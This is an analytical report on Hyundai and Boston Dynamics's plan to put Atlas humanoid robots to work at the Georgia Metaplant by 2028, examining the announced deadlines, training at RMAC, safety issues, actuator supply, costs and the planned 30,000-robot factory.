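# Hyundai and Boston Dynamics's plan to put Atlas humanoid robots to work by 2028

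## What Hyundai and Boston Dynamics announced in January 2026

Atlas is a humanoid robot that the American company Boston Dynamics makes for factory work. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean maker of Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars, controls Boston Dynamics and expects to be its biggest customer. On 5 January 2026, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, the two companies presented the version of Atlas they intend to sell. Hyundai said Atlas would start work at the group's car plant in Georgia in 2028 and do harder jobs by 2030. It also said the group would be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

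### The companies, the plant and the robot

Boston Dynamics built Atlas before Hyundai took an interest in it. The first version was made for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and debuted publicly on 11 July 2013. According to DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts*, it stood six feet two inches tall and weighed 330 pounds. A tether connected it to a power supply and to the computer through which a human operator gave it commands. DARPA gave seven of these robots to teams in its Robotics Challenge, a contest in tasks a robot might face after a disaster. Atlas then spent about a decade as a hydraulic research robot, best known for parkour and dancing. In April 2024 Boston Dynamics introduced an all-electric Atlas, and the company dates the robot's commercial life from that change.

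In June 2021, Hyundai Motor Group announced that it had completed its purchase of a controlling 80 percent stake in Boston Dynamics from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, in a deal that valued the firm at $1.1 billion (Hyundai Motor Group, 2021). Boston Dynamics was then selling one robot, the four-legged Spot, which customers use mostly for inspection. It has since added Stretch, a wheeled machine that unloads boxes in warehouses. The word "robots" in the January promises can cover Spot and Stretch as well as Atlas.

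The Georgia plant is Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (the Metaplant), in Bryan County near Savannah. It cost $7.6 billion, and Hyundai celebrated its opening in March 2025 with a plan to raise capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year, as Bynum (2025) reported in *Hyundai celebrates opening of new $7.6 billion EV plant in Georgia*. Manufacturing Dive put the initial capacity at 300,000. Capacity is the number of vehicles or robots a factory could make in a year. Actual output can be far lower while a line is starting up or when orders are thin.

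The Metaplant also houses the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), which recreates the conditions of a car production site so that Atlas can be trained and tested there (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). According to WardsAuto, the centre also collects data and checks the robots before commercial production work begins. A robot at RMAC is therefore at the Metaplant but not yet working on its production lines.

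Hyundai plans to use Atlas for two jobs, parts sequencing and component assembly. In sequencing, the robot picks parts and arranges them in the order the assembly line will need them. A plant that builds several models and trims on one line needs a lot of this work. Component assembly is harder because the robot has to align parts and control the force it applies as it fits them together. Boston Dynamics spent 2025 on sequencing because the job was varied enough to teach the robot general skills and a customer would pay for it.

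The product version of Atlas announced in January has 56 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) and can lift up to 50 kilograms. The Atlas that walked around the stage in Las Vegas was an earlier prototype, and an engineer steered it from nearby, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026). Boston Dynamics lists this kind of remote control, called teleoperation, as one of three ways to run the product version, along with autonomous operation and steering from a tablet. It has also used teleoperated demonstrations to train the robot. Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, is to supply the actuators, the motor units that move the joints.

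### Promises and dates

Hyundai and Boston Dynamics issued separate press releases on 5 January. Boston Dynamics (2026) made promises only for the next year or so. It said it would start production at its Boston headquarters immediately, ship fleets to RMAC and to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind "in the coming months", and add customers in early 2027. The 2028 and 2030 dates appear only in Hyundai Motor Group (2026), a much longer release on the group's robotics strategy, which also gave 2026 as the year RMAC would open.

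When a promise names only a year, the deadline in this table is 31 December of that year, which favors the companies.

| Promise | Date given | Made by | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of the product version starts | "Immediately" | Boston Dynamics | Boston Dynamics is building product-version robots in Boston in early 2026 |
| Fleets go to RMAC and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Boston Dynamics | Several robots reach each of the two by 31 December 2026 |
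| RMAC opens | 2026 | Hyundai Motor Group | The centre is open and training robots by 31 December 2026 |
| Further customers join | Early 2027 | Boston Dynamics | At least two more customers sign up in the first months of 2027 |
| Parts sequencing starts at the Metaplant | 2028 | Hyundai Motor Group | Atlas does the job regularly on a live line by 31 December 2028 |
| Component assembly follows | By 2030 | Hyundai Motor Group | Atlas fits parts together in regular production by 31 December 2030 |
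| A production system for 30,000 robots a year exists | By 2028 | Hyundai Motor Group | Factory and suppliers could make robots at that rate by 31 December 2028 |

Boston Dynamics wrote of "adding" customers in "early 2027", which could mean signing contracts or delivering robots. The summary at the top of its release gives the date only as "next year". In January, Hyundai didn't say which plant would use Atlas for component assembly, so a start at any of the group's factories would count.

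The word "deployment" is more ambiguous. Boston Dynamics used it for the robots it would send to a training centre and a research laboratory in 2026, so in that sense Atlas was due to be "deployed" at Hyundai within the year. The 2028 promise, by contrast, is for regular work on a live production line that depends on the robot doing its job. Training, trials and demonstrations do not fulfil that promise, even inside the Metaplant.

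### When 2028 starts to count

Hyundai's release gives the date for putting Atlas to work at the Metaplant in two ways. A summary point at the top and the passage on RMAC use "by 2028", while the paragraph on the rollout uses "Beginning in 2028". Taken strictly, "by 2028" means the robots must be at work by the end of December 2027, whereas "Beginning in 2028" allows them to start up to twelve months later. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrote "by 2028", while Reuters, in *Hyundai Motor Group plans to deploy humanoid robots at US factory* (2026), wrote "starting in 2028".

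The later deadline is fairer because it comes from the more detailed passage and the group has since repeated it. In a statement of 16 July 2026, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said that it "currently plans" to deploy Atlas at the Metaplant "beginning in 2028". A start in the autumn of 2028 would therefore be on time. For component assembly and the 30,000 robots, Hyundai wrote only "by". But since it used "by 2028" and "beginning in 2028" for the same event, "by 2030" probably means by the end of 2030.

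Hyundai also made wider use of Atlas conditional on "process-by-process validation", meaning the robot moves to a new process only after the group is satisfied with safety and quality there. The group did not include a pass mark in the release, such as an error rate, a speed compared with a human worker's, or a number of hours without help. Hyundai will therefore judge the results itself, and outsiders will be able to see only whether it deploys Atlas.

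The July statement expanded the January condition, making the wider use of Atlas, including component assembly, "subject to continued technology validation, operational readiness and business requirements". "Business requirements" goes beyond the January wording because it would let the group hold back a robot that works well but costs too much. As written, the condition applies to the expansion after sequencing, not to the 2028 start, although July's "currently plans" is softer than January's "will be introduced".

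Neither company said how many robots should be at work at the Metaplant in 2028. Reuters noted in its first report from Las Vegas that Hyundai had not disclosed the number or cost of the robots. A single Atlas sequencing parts on a regular shift would literally fulfill the promise, but that would be a small success for a group with such plans. Judging the result in 2028 will therefore require the number of robots at work as well as the date they started.

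Neither release gave a more exact count than "tens of thousands", and the two used that figure for different sets of robots. Boston Dynamics wrote that Hyundai was preparing to deploy tens of thousands of "Boston Dynamics' robots" in its factories, which would include Spot and Stretch. Hyundai expected its global network to generate demand for tens of thousands of "Atlas units". Neither company gave a year, so the figure cannot be used to test whether the plan is on track.

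### The 30,000 robots

The figure of 30,000 was more than four months old when Hyundai presented it at CES. The plan behind it had grown in steps over 2025. On 25 March Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced that it would invest $21 billion in the United States from 2025 to 2028. Of this, $6 billion was for future industries, partnerships and energy, including a "mass-production system" to be set up with Boston Dynamics. Hyundai did not mention a robot factory or a number of robots in that announcement. On 3 April Boston Dynamics (2025) reported that the group would buy tens of thousands of its robots "in the next few years" and would deploy Atlas at the Metaplant "in the future".

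Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced the factory on 26 August 2025, when it raised its American investment by $5 billion to $26 billion. The plan included a robotics facility with an annual capacity of 30,000 units. The group gave no site or opening date and did not mention Atlas. The Asia Business Daily, in *Hyundai Motor Group to Invest $26 Billion in U.S. Over Four Years*, reported that all of the added $5 billion would go to this factory. Hyundai's announcement was less definite and spread the new money over cars, steel and robotics.

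The factory, its capacity, the bulk purchase and the plan to use Atlas at the Metaplant were all public before CES. The January announcements added the product version of Atlas, a first job and its planned year, a second job planned for a later year, the opening date of RMAC, and a 2028 date for the factory's capacity of 30,000 robots. Boston Dynamics presented its partnership with Google DeepMind as new, but it had already listed DeepMind among its new partners in April 2025.

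Hyundai mentions a capacity of 30,000 robots twice in its January release. It first sets a goal of having, by 2028, a production system "capable of manufacturing 30,000 robot units annually", but doesn't give a location. Several paragraphs later, it includes a new U.S. robotics facility with a capacity of 30,000 units in its $26 billion plan, but doesn't give an opening date. These are most likely the same project, since the number is the same and the investment runs to 2028. However, the release doesn't confirm this, and the group also spoke of building a "robot manufacturing and foundry plant" without naming a country.

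The announcement can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading is that the new American factory will be equipped and supplied to make 30,000 robots a year by the start of 2028. The loose reading is that the group will reach that capacity by the end of 2028, across any combination of sites. Both readings concern capacity, so a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year but made only 3,000 would meet either one.

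Both also include robots of every kind. The Asia Business Daily reported in August 2025 that the factory would make Atlas, Spot and Stretch, and WardsAuto a year later described the 30,000 as humanoids and other robots. Hyundai did little to make this clear at CES. In its release, the sentence after the figure is about the merits of Atlas and the group's commitment to "scaling" it, so a hurried reader could easily think the number covers only Atlas.

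Some reporters misstated the plan. Axios reported in *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* that Hyundai planned to manufacture 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year at the Metaplant. Hyundai had announced a factory with the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year, without specifying Atlas or naming a site. The confusion over the site may come from RMAC, which is at the Metaplant and which Axios mentions later in the article.

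In *30,000 Robots By 2028*, Hogan (2026) also reported capacity as output, writing that Hyundai would build 30,000 robots a year from 2028. He correctly applied the figure to robots of all kinds, noting that only some would look like humans. He treated the production system and the American factory as separate, with the factory able to make 30,000 "on its own". Reuters stayed closest to the source. Its updated story, *Hyundai Motor to Deploy Humanoid Robots at Georgia Plant in 2028* (2026), says Hyundai is aiming for a factory "capable of manufacturing 30,000 robot units annually by 2028", which combines the two passages into one project but otherwise matches what Hyundai promised. In January, neither company set a target of making 30,000 Atlas robots in 2028, so falling short of that number would not by itself break a promise.

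## Training Atlas for factory work

Before Atlas can start sequencing parts at the Metaplant in 2028, it must be able to pick the right part and put it in the right place for a whole shift, near people and with little help. Boston Dynamics has published detailed specifications for the robot's body but far less about how well it does this work. Training at Hyundai's own centre began only in June 2026.

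### The specifications

An elbow has one degree of freedom, because it only bends, while a shoulder has three. A robot arm needs six to put its hand at any point within reach and at any angle. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom across its whole body, and its joints can turn all the way round. CBS News reported that it can rotate its upper body 180 degrees, so at a sequencing station it could take a part from a rack and twist to a cart behind it without moving its feet. No wires cross the rotating joints, which removes a common cause of breakdowns. This design makes more movements possible, but it isn't evidence of skill, because the software also has more joints to control.

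The 50-kilogram lift that the companies advertised at CES is Atlas's peak. Boston Dynamics' sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), lists 50 kilograms as the "instant" capacity, 30 as the sustained capacity and 20 as the capacity for one hand. The sustained capacity matters most for factory work. The lifting formula of NIOSH, the US agency for workplace safety research, allows a person at most 23 kilograms, even in ideal conditions. If Atlas can lift 30 kilograms all day, it could do some jobs that now take a hoist or two workers.

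Heavy lifting cuts Atlas's battery life from four hours to two. The robot walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in about three minutes. In an eight-hour shift of heavy work, it would need three swaps, losing about nine minutes plus walking time. A battery recharges in an hour and a half, so one spare per robot would be enough to keep it running around the clock. Battery life is therefore unlikely to hold the plan back, provided that the swap works every time.

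Claims about how quickly Atlas learns are harder to assess. Axios reported that Atlas could learn most tasks in less than a day. Boston Dynamics says more narrowly that customers can customize the robot for their application in less than a day. But the company spent 2025 on sequencing, began training at RMAC in 2026, and does not expect Atlas to do that job on a live line until 2028. The single day probably covers adapting an existing skill or getting a first working attempt at a new one, since bringing a job up to factory standard evidently takes much longer.

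Boston Dynamics also promises that once one Atlas has learned a task, the whole fleet can do it. This is the easiest claim to believe, because the skill is software that engineers can copy. Hyundai would pay for the training once and use the result in many plants. Kia, for example, plans to bring Atlas to its Georgia factory in the second half of 2029, using data from the Metaplant. Copying the software would also copy any faults, and a skill learned at one station may fail at another where the racks or lighting differ.

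### What Atlas has done in public

The best public evidence is a trial in October 2025. A research model 1.75 meters tall, 15 centimeters shorter than the product version, sorted roof racks for the assembly line at the Georgia plant, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Zack Jackowski, who then ran the Atlas program, told CBS that this was the first time the robot had left the laboratory to do real work. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) describes workers watching as Atlas practiced the job without human help. Weindl, who places the trial in the parts warehouse, writes a little more cautiously in *Atlas sorts car parts* that the robot worked largely without human help.

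Boston Dynamics has called the same trial a "completed deployment" in its launch post and "field testing" on its product page, *Atlas*. "Field testing" is the better description because the robot was practicing, though it was doing the kind of work planned for 2028, at the plant where Hyundai wants it done.

The stage demonstration at CES, in which an engineer steered the prototype, is much weaker evidence. Atlas got up from the floor, walked about for several minutes and waved to the crowd (WBUR, 2026), but it did no factory work. The demonstration showed that the prototype moves well, but not whether the product version can sort parts by itself.

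In May 2026, Boston Dynamics published a video of Atlas moving a 23-kilogram refrigerator onto a table, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. A documentary filmed inside RMAC, which Boston Dynamics made with Hyundai and Bloomberg's media studio, followed on 30 September. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes Atlas bending down in front of a car, gripping a wheel and tire with both arms and lifting them. The robot also carries parts to and from a workbench and moves around a vehicle alongside another Atlas, while researchers stand close by and watch their monitors. Edited footage like this can show that a robot completed a task, but not how many attempts it took.

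Boston Dynamics gives no success rate, picking speed or total hours worked for Atlas in its sales sheet, product page or launch announcement. These figures are also missing from The Robot Report's and The Decoder's accounts of the roof-rack trial and from The Korea Daily's account of the documentary. In May, *Hyundai Motor Group plans deployment of 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots*, a commentary on the industry site Humanoid Guide, listed performance metrics among the details still to come.

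### How Atlas learns a job

Training starts with teleoperation. An operator in a VR headset steers Atlas through the task while the robot records its movements and sensor data. Scott Kuindersma, who leads robotics research at Boston Dynamics, told CBS that when an operator can do a task this way several times, the recordings can train a model to do it autonomously. This step also tests the hardware. If a skilled person can't do the job through the robot's hands, the model has no good example to learn from.

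Engineers then train an AI model on the recordings. The model learns to produce the movement the operator made at each moment from what the robot sensed. The recordings need to be varied, because a model trained only on runs where nothing went wrong may not respond correctly when a part slips or a bin is out of place.

Boston Dynamics also trains Atlas in simulation. When the CBS correspondent Bill Whitaker put on a motion-capture suit to teach the robot jumping jacks, walking and gestures, the company used the data to train 4,000 virtual robots in six hours. Virtual robots can fall thousands of times without damage, until the software finds a way of moving that works. Simulation works better for walking and balance than for handling parts, because friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately.

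Next, the real robot repeats the job at RMAC, among car bodies, shelves and workbenches arranged as they would be in a plant. Engineers feed data from its successes and failures back into the model and return the improved robot to work, according to *'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화* (최, 2026). Atlas has to pass validation at RMAC before it joins a production line, and Hyundai intends to continue this cycle afterward. In a statement carried by Automotive Logistics, the company described combining RMAC's data with operating data from its "software-defined factory", a system that links a plant's machines, robots and production records.

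In the autumn of 2026, trainers at RMAC were still controlling Atlas by teleoperation for some of the work, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Teleoperation is a normal way to collect data, but its use means that footage from the centre doesn't prove the robot was working on its own.

Boston Dynamics plans to give Atlas foundation models from Google DeepMind, which it expects will help the robot learn tasks faster, though it hasn't said by how much. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data before anyone teaches them a particular job. A robot that already recognizes a bin or a bracket should need fewer demonstrations to learn what to do with it. SiliconANGLE's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics join forces to bring humanoid robots to factories* (2026) points to two models that DeepMind already had: Gemini Robotics 1.5,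 which controls a robot's movements, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which reasons about its surroundings.

The January plan also included shipping a fleet of Atlas robots to DeepMind in 2026. Lee and 凤凰网, in their reports on RMAC's opening, confirm that Atlas is working at RMAC, but neither mentions a delivery to DeepMind, so that part of the plan remains unconfirmed.

Atlas runs on Nvidia's processors, and Boston Dynamics uses GR00T, Nvidia's framework for humanoid robots. In October 2025 Hyundai Motor Group announced that it and Nvidia were building an "AI factory", a computing centre to train and check models for cars, plants and robots. The group had also begun using Nvidia's Omniverse and Cosmos software to build digital twins (detailed simulations) of its car factories. The two companies expanded the alliance in June 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Seoul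 that they were "very very close" to industrializing robotics (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*). Huang was selling to Hyundai, so his optimism shouldn't count for much. Neither partner can provide recordings of Atlas handling Hyundai's own parts, which have to come from RMAC and the plant.

### RMAC's first months

Hyundai started pilot operation at RMAC in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September, so some reports date the opening to June and others to September. Atlas is learning to prepare materials for logistics and to sort parts into assembly order, according to Lee.

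Lee does not list fitting parts together, the harder job planned for 2030. *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, Hansen's (2026) account of a visit to the Metaplant, gives examples of this work. The plant has more than 300 robots in general assembly, where managers say a typical plant might have 30, yet workers still maneuver seat belts into position and check that buttons snap into place. Sorting roof racks gives a robot little practice at handling a seat belt, which changes shape as it moves, or pressing in a button with the right force.

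Hyundai has given two dates for enlarging the centre. At its investor day on 26 August 2026, Hyundai (2026) promised to expand RMAC tenfold "by end of year". Manufacturing Dive reported the same deadline from the chief executive, José Muñoz, but he spoke of more than a tenfold expansion. Less than four weeks later, the group said it would build a separate facility at the Metaplant in 2027, about ten times the size of the present one. 최 and 凤凰网 both describe the plan as a move to the larger building.

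Both dates much more likely refer to one project than to two, and the date either slipped or was wrong in August. Two separate tenfold expansions would make the centre a hundred times its present size. Hyundai could have meant to start construction in 2026 and move in the following year, but the August wording was that the site would expand by the end of the year. The January promise was only to open RMAC in 2026, so the change doesn't break it. The change could still matter for 2028, because a larger site would let more robots practise at once. If it opens late in 2027, Hyundai will have at most about a year to use it before the last date for Atlas to start on the line.

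Boston Dynamics also plans to test Atlas outside the car industry for the first time, starting early in 2027 at major sites of GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer that already uses Spot. According to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), the tests are meant to identify suitable tasks, determine what Atlas would need to meet the customer's requirements, and begin training it for particular jobs. 권 (2026), in *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*, adds that the companies have not yet chosen the tasks or a date for commercial use. The project is at an earlier stage than the work at RMAC, where Hyundai has already chosen the first job.

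The 99 percent success rate in the GlobalFoundries announcement is for Spot, a four-legged robot. Two Spot robots have made more than 90,000 inspections at the company's Singapore plant since April. Spot walks a route taking readings and can usually repeat one that goes wrong, whereas Atlas has to pick up a part and put it down correctly while an assembly line waits.

### What 99 percent would mean on a line

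Suppose Atlas makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift, or about one every 29 seconds. With a 99 percent success rate, it would make ten errors a shift, and with 99.9 percent it would make one. Ten robots at the lower rate would make a hundred errors a shift, and someone would have to find and correct each of them.

Sequencing makes this worse because every part on a cart has to be right. If a robot picks each part with 99 percent accuracy and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-part cart is entirely correct is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. About nine of the 50 carts in a shift would then contain a mistake. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance rises to 98 percent, and about one cart would contain a mistake. A worker who spots a wrong part can swap it in seconds. If nobody notices, the line may have to stop, or the wrong trim may end up on a car.

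Short demonstrations cannot show which of these rates a robot has reached. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 picks, an engineer would need to see about 3,000 picks in a row without an error, or three full shifts in this example. RMAC could easily run such a test, and Hyundai could publish the result.

Figure, a Californian competitor, has published numbers of this kind from a test of its Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the robot loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. In November 2025 Figure reported that over 11 months the robot had loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running time, helping to produce over 30,000 cars. Figure's target was to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift, with no human intervention. That is about 72 parts an hour over the whole test, or 576 in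 eight hours, well short of the 1,000 in the example above.

Loading the same few parts all day is simpler than sequencing parts for several models, so Figure's results don't predict how Atlas will perform. Still, Figure has stronger public evidence from a working car plant. Atlas may be the more capable robot, but Boston Dynamics hasn't released the data outsiders would need to compare the two.

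### Working near people

Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to work without a fence around it. The robot pauses when it detects someone within a certain radius and waits for them to pass. It also has padding and few places where a hand could get caught. These features reduce the danger from a moving arm, but a robot on two legs can also fall. During the CBS visit to Boston Dynamics, the research model fell over while attempting a duck walk. The product version weighs 90 kilograms without a load.

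Safety rules for industrial robots were developed for machines bolted to the floor. If a person gets too close, such a robot can stop safely by cutting the power to its motors and locking its brakes. A walking robot that cuts its power may collapse on the person. It needs another way to stop safely, such as standing still while balancing or lowering itself to the ground under control. In 2025 a committee of ISO, the international standards body, was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep balancing to stay upright.

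Hyundai will have to do its own safety work regardless of that standard's final text. The existing standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, calls for a risk assessment of the whole installation, including the tools, the load and the people nearby. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, has no rule specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards. For Atlas, that means showing what happens when the robot loses its balance while holding a heavy part, or fails to notice someone stepping out from behind a rack.

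Boston Dynamics has not said how close a person can come before Atlas pauses. A wider radius would give people more protection, but it would stop the robot more often in a busy parts aisle, leaving it less time to sequence parts.

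## Building 30,000 robots a year

To make 30,000 robots a year, a factory open 250 days a year would have to finish 120 a day, or one every eight minutes over two eight-hour shifts. Car plants work much faster. On the same hours, the Metaplant's initial capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year means one every 48 seconds, so the pace alone shouldn't trouble Hyundai. But in early 2026 Boston Dynamics was making about one Atlas a week, and by early December Hyundai had not named a site for the robot factory.

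### Production in Massachusetts

The best figure for Atlas output comes from former Boston Dynamics employees. They said the company was making roughly four of the robots a month, according to *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, a May article on the news site Semafor (Jones, 2026). At that rate, it would make about 48 a year. A spokesperson replied that the company was switching from the prototype to the production version and "quickly scaling up our capacity", so the total for 2026 could be well above 48. Boston Dynamics has not published that total.

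*Hyundai Unveils Factory‑Bound Atlas, Sets 2028 Deployment and 30,000‑Unit Annual Target*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, gives a much higher number. It says a pilot line in Massachusetts can already produce "up to 1,000" Atlas robots. If that means 1,000 a year, it is about 83 a month, or twenty times what the former employees described. Both figures could be true, since a line can run far below its capacity while engineers are still changing the design. But neither company appears to have confirmed the larger one, so it's safer not to rely on it.

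On 24 June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it would spend $100 million turning a 323,000-square-foot building in Waltham, near its present headquarters, into a centre for robotics and AI. Massachusetts awarded the company $25 million toward the work. The building will replace three nearby sites and add manufacturing space, and the company expects to create 1,250 jobs by 2033. It plans to move in gradually from mid-2027.

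The announcement includes no production capacity figure. Atlas will share the building with Spot, Stretch, research and training, so Waltham looks like a way to make more robots until the large factory opens. The former employees had said a new manufacturing facility would open within months, which doesn't match a move in mid-2027. They may have meant a smaller site, or the schedule may have changed.

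### Actuators for 11,000 robots

The actuators in the robot's joints are its most expensive parts. They make up about 60 percent of a humanoid's material cost, according to Hyundai Mobis in a report by The Investor, a Korean business site. Mobis has won the entire order for Atlas's actuators, the brokerage LS Securities noted in Financial News' *30,000 Atlas Units Would Mean 1.4 Trillion Won* (2026). Buying from a sister company makes planning easier, but a delay at Mobis would hold up every Atlas.

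Mobis is still at an early stage. It was due to start making prototype actuators in November 2026, according to *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다* (함, 2026). *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026) reported that the group wants its core parts ready for mass production in 2027, a year before Atlas starts work at the Metaplant.

Mobis plans to build an American plant for larger volumes. According to slides that Hyundai Motor Group (2026) showed investors in Boston in May, the plant is due to launch in 2028 with a capacity of more than 350,000 actuators a year. In early September, Financial News reported that construction had not yet started.

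A capacity of 350,000 actuators a year looks too small for 30,000 robots. LS Securities counts 31 actuators in the body of each Atlas, so 30,000 robots would need 930,000 actuators a year, and 350,000 would be enough for about 11,300 robots.

Other reports give lower counts of actuators per robot. Asia Business Daily wrote in May that each Atlas would have about ten, and The Investor wrote that industry officials expected more than ten. At ten per robot, 350,000 actuators would be enough for 35,000 robots. But ten is too few for a humanoid, because two arms that can position and turn their hands freely need at least twelve between them, and the robot needs more to walk. The estimate may come from dividing 350,000 by 30,000, which gives 11.7. LS Securities' count fits a machine with 56 degrees of freedom much better, especially if many of the 25 it leaves out are in the hands.

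Mobis could close the gap by expanding the American plant or shipping actuators from Korea. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because the 30,000 robots include Spot and Stretch, which may need fewer of these actuators or none. But the group wants at least 25,000 Atlas robots for its own factories, and those robots alone would need 775,000 actuators, more than two years of the plant's planned output. Unless Mobis finds more capacity, the plant would limit Atlas production to about 11,000 a year, even if the robot factory were finished.

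Korean companies are preparing to supply many of the other parts. In late October, 권 named the battery maker Samsung SDI as one of them and said Nvidia's chips were the exception to Korean supply. Hyundai set up an office in May to buy robot parts. The office is meant to secure actuators, grippers and head modules at a competitive price, according to the Miami Herald. 최 said in October that the remaining work included standardizing the parts supply and the production process.

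### What each robot costs to make

According to Asia Business Daily, an Atlas would cost $140,000 to make in the first phase of mass production and $30,000 once production passes 50,000 robots. The Investor gives almost the same numbers but calls them industry estimates, so Hyundai may not have adopted them as targets.

The lower figure of $30,000 is hard to reconcile with the expected price of the actuators. LS Securities assumed they would sell for $800 to $1,100 each in mass production, so the 31 in each robot would come to between $24,800 and $34,100. That would leave little or nothing for the battery, computer and hands. If actuators stay at 60 percent of the cost, a $30,000 robot can have only $18,000 worth of them, or about $580 each. Mobis's cost will be lower than its selling price, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. A cost of $40,000 to $60,000 per robot would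 fit the brokerage's assumptions better.

Boston Dynamics has reported cutting the cost of some components by 60 to 80 percent in moving from the prototype to the production version, according to The Korea Daily. The report doesn't identify the components, so the effect on the robot's total cost is unclear. If they made up a fifth of that cost, an 80 percent cut would lower the total by 16 percent. If they included the actuators, the total could fall by close to half.

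### A factory without a site

The American factory appears in the May slides as "Robotics in America", a mass-production facility for "diverse robots" with a planned launch in 2028 and an initial capacity of 30,000 a year. The January announcement left it unclear whether the number, the country and the year all belonged to a single project, and the slides confirm that they do. They also confirm that the capacity isn't reserved for Atlas.

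The companies have not said where the factory will be. At the investor day on 26 August, Muñoz said the group was "actively looking for opportunities" and that the site was not final, Manufacturing Dive reported. He suggested more details would follow. 김 (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*, complained that the event had only confirmed the existing plan for Atlas.

The Korea Daily was almost certainly mistaken when it wrote on 1 October that the group "has built" an American facility capable of producing 30,000 robots a year. Hyundai would have had to choose a site, put up a factory and equip it within five weeks of Muñoz's remarks. Three days later 凤凰网 described the factory as still to be built, and on 20 October 최 still treated the production system as a goal for 2028. The Korea Daily's writer may have confused the factory with RMAC, which had just opened.

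Hyundai is also planning a robot cluster at Saemangeum, on South Korea's west coast. It too would make about 30,000 robots a year, on a budget of 400 billion won, according to Pulse 2.0's *Hyundai*. It includes foundry operations, so it may be the "robot manufacturing and foundry plant" that Hyundai mentioned in January without naming a country. At the exchange rate LS Securities used, 400 billion won is less than $300 million, so it is doubtful that the American factory, with the same capacity, will use all of the $5 billion that some reports assign to it.

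The timelines of three recent Hyundai projects help indicate whether a new American factory could be ready in time. Hyundai broke ground at the Metaplant in October 2022 and finished its first car there two years later, according to Harvard Growth Lab (2026). Dnistran reported in *Hyundai's New $2 Billion EV Factory Can Build 200,000 Cars Per Year* on 3 December 2026 that an electric car plant in Ulsan took about three years. According to 최, a steel mill in Louisiana was scheduled to break ground in September 2026 and start commercial operation in the first quarter of 2029.

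| Comparable project | Time from groundbreaking to start | Latest groundbreaking for a start by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaplant, Georgia | 2 years | December 2026 |
| Steel mill, Louisiana (planned) | About 2½ years | Mid-2026 |
| Electric car plant, Ulsan | About 3 years | End of 2025 |

Only the Metaplant's pace still leaves Hyundai any time, and it leaves very little. Hyundai also took five months to break ground on that site after announcing it. If it announced a robot site in January 2027 and matched the Metaplant's schedule, the first robot would come off the line in mid-2029.

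A robot factory could be quicker to build than a car factory because it needs no paint shop or presses for stamping car bodies, and Hyundai might rent or buy an existing building. Boston Dynamics expects to start moving into its Waltham building about a year after announcing it. On that schedule, Hyundai could choose a building as late as the end of 2027 and still start making robots in 2028.

Even after a production line starts, a factory can make 30,000 robots a year only if its machines run at the planned speed and its suppliers keep up. A factory with that capacity no longer looks achievable by the start of 2028. It is still possible by the end of 2028, but probably only in an existing building and with more actuators than Mobis has so far planned.

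The group's chairman may expect a slower schedule. In April, the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* (2026) gave 2030 as his date for producing 30,000 Atlas robots a year. This could be compatible with the 2028 target for capacity, since a factory could open in 2028 and take two years to reach full production. But the chairman's date is a reason to doubt that the group will build 30,000 humanoids in 2028.

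### Who has ordered the robots

In August Muñoz said that customers had guaranteed the first 25,000 orders. Those customers are most likely Hyundai and Kia themselves, because the number matches a plan the group presented in May to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants before selling to outsiders. In its slides, the group called this "captive demand", meaning demand from within the group.

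That makes the guarantee useful to the factory but weak evidence of a market. The group can open the factory without having to find buyers, and Mobis can invest in its plant with some idea of what it will sell. But the group has published no contracts or penalties, and its conditions for wider use of Atlas would let it cut or delay its own orders.

The 25,000 robots the group has said it will take are ten months' production at full capacity. After that, the factory would need more orders from the group, outside customers, or enough demand for Spot and Stretch to fill the line. The reported fall in Atlas's cost to $30,000 depends on making 50,000 robots, twice the group's announced demand. Possible outside buyers such as GlobalFoundries are only about to begin tests.

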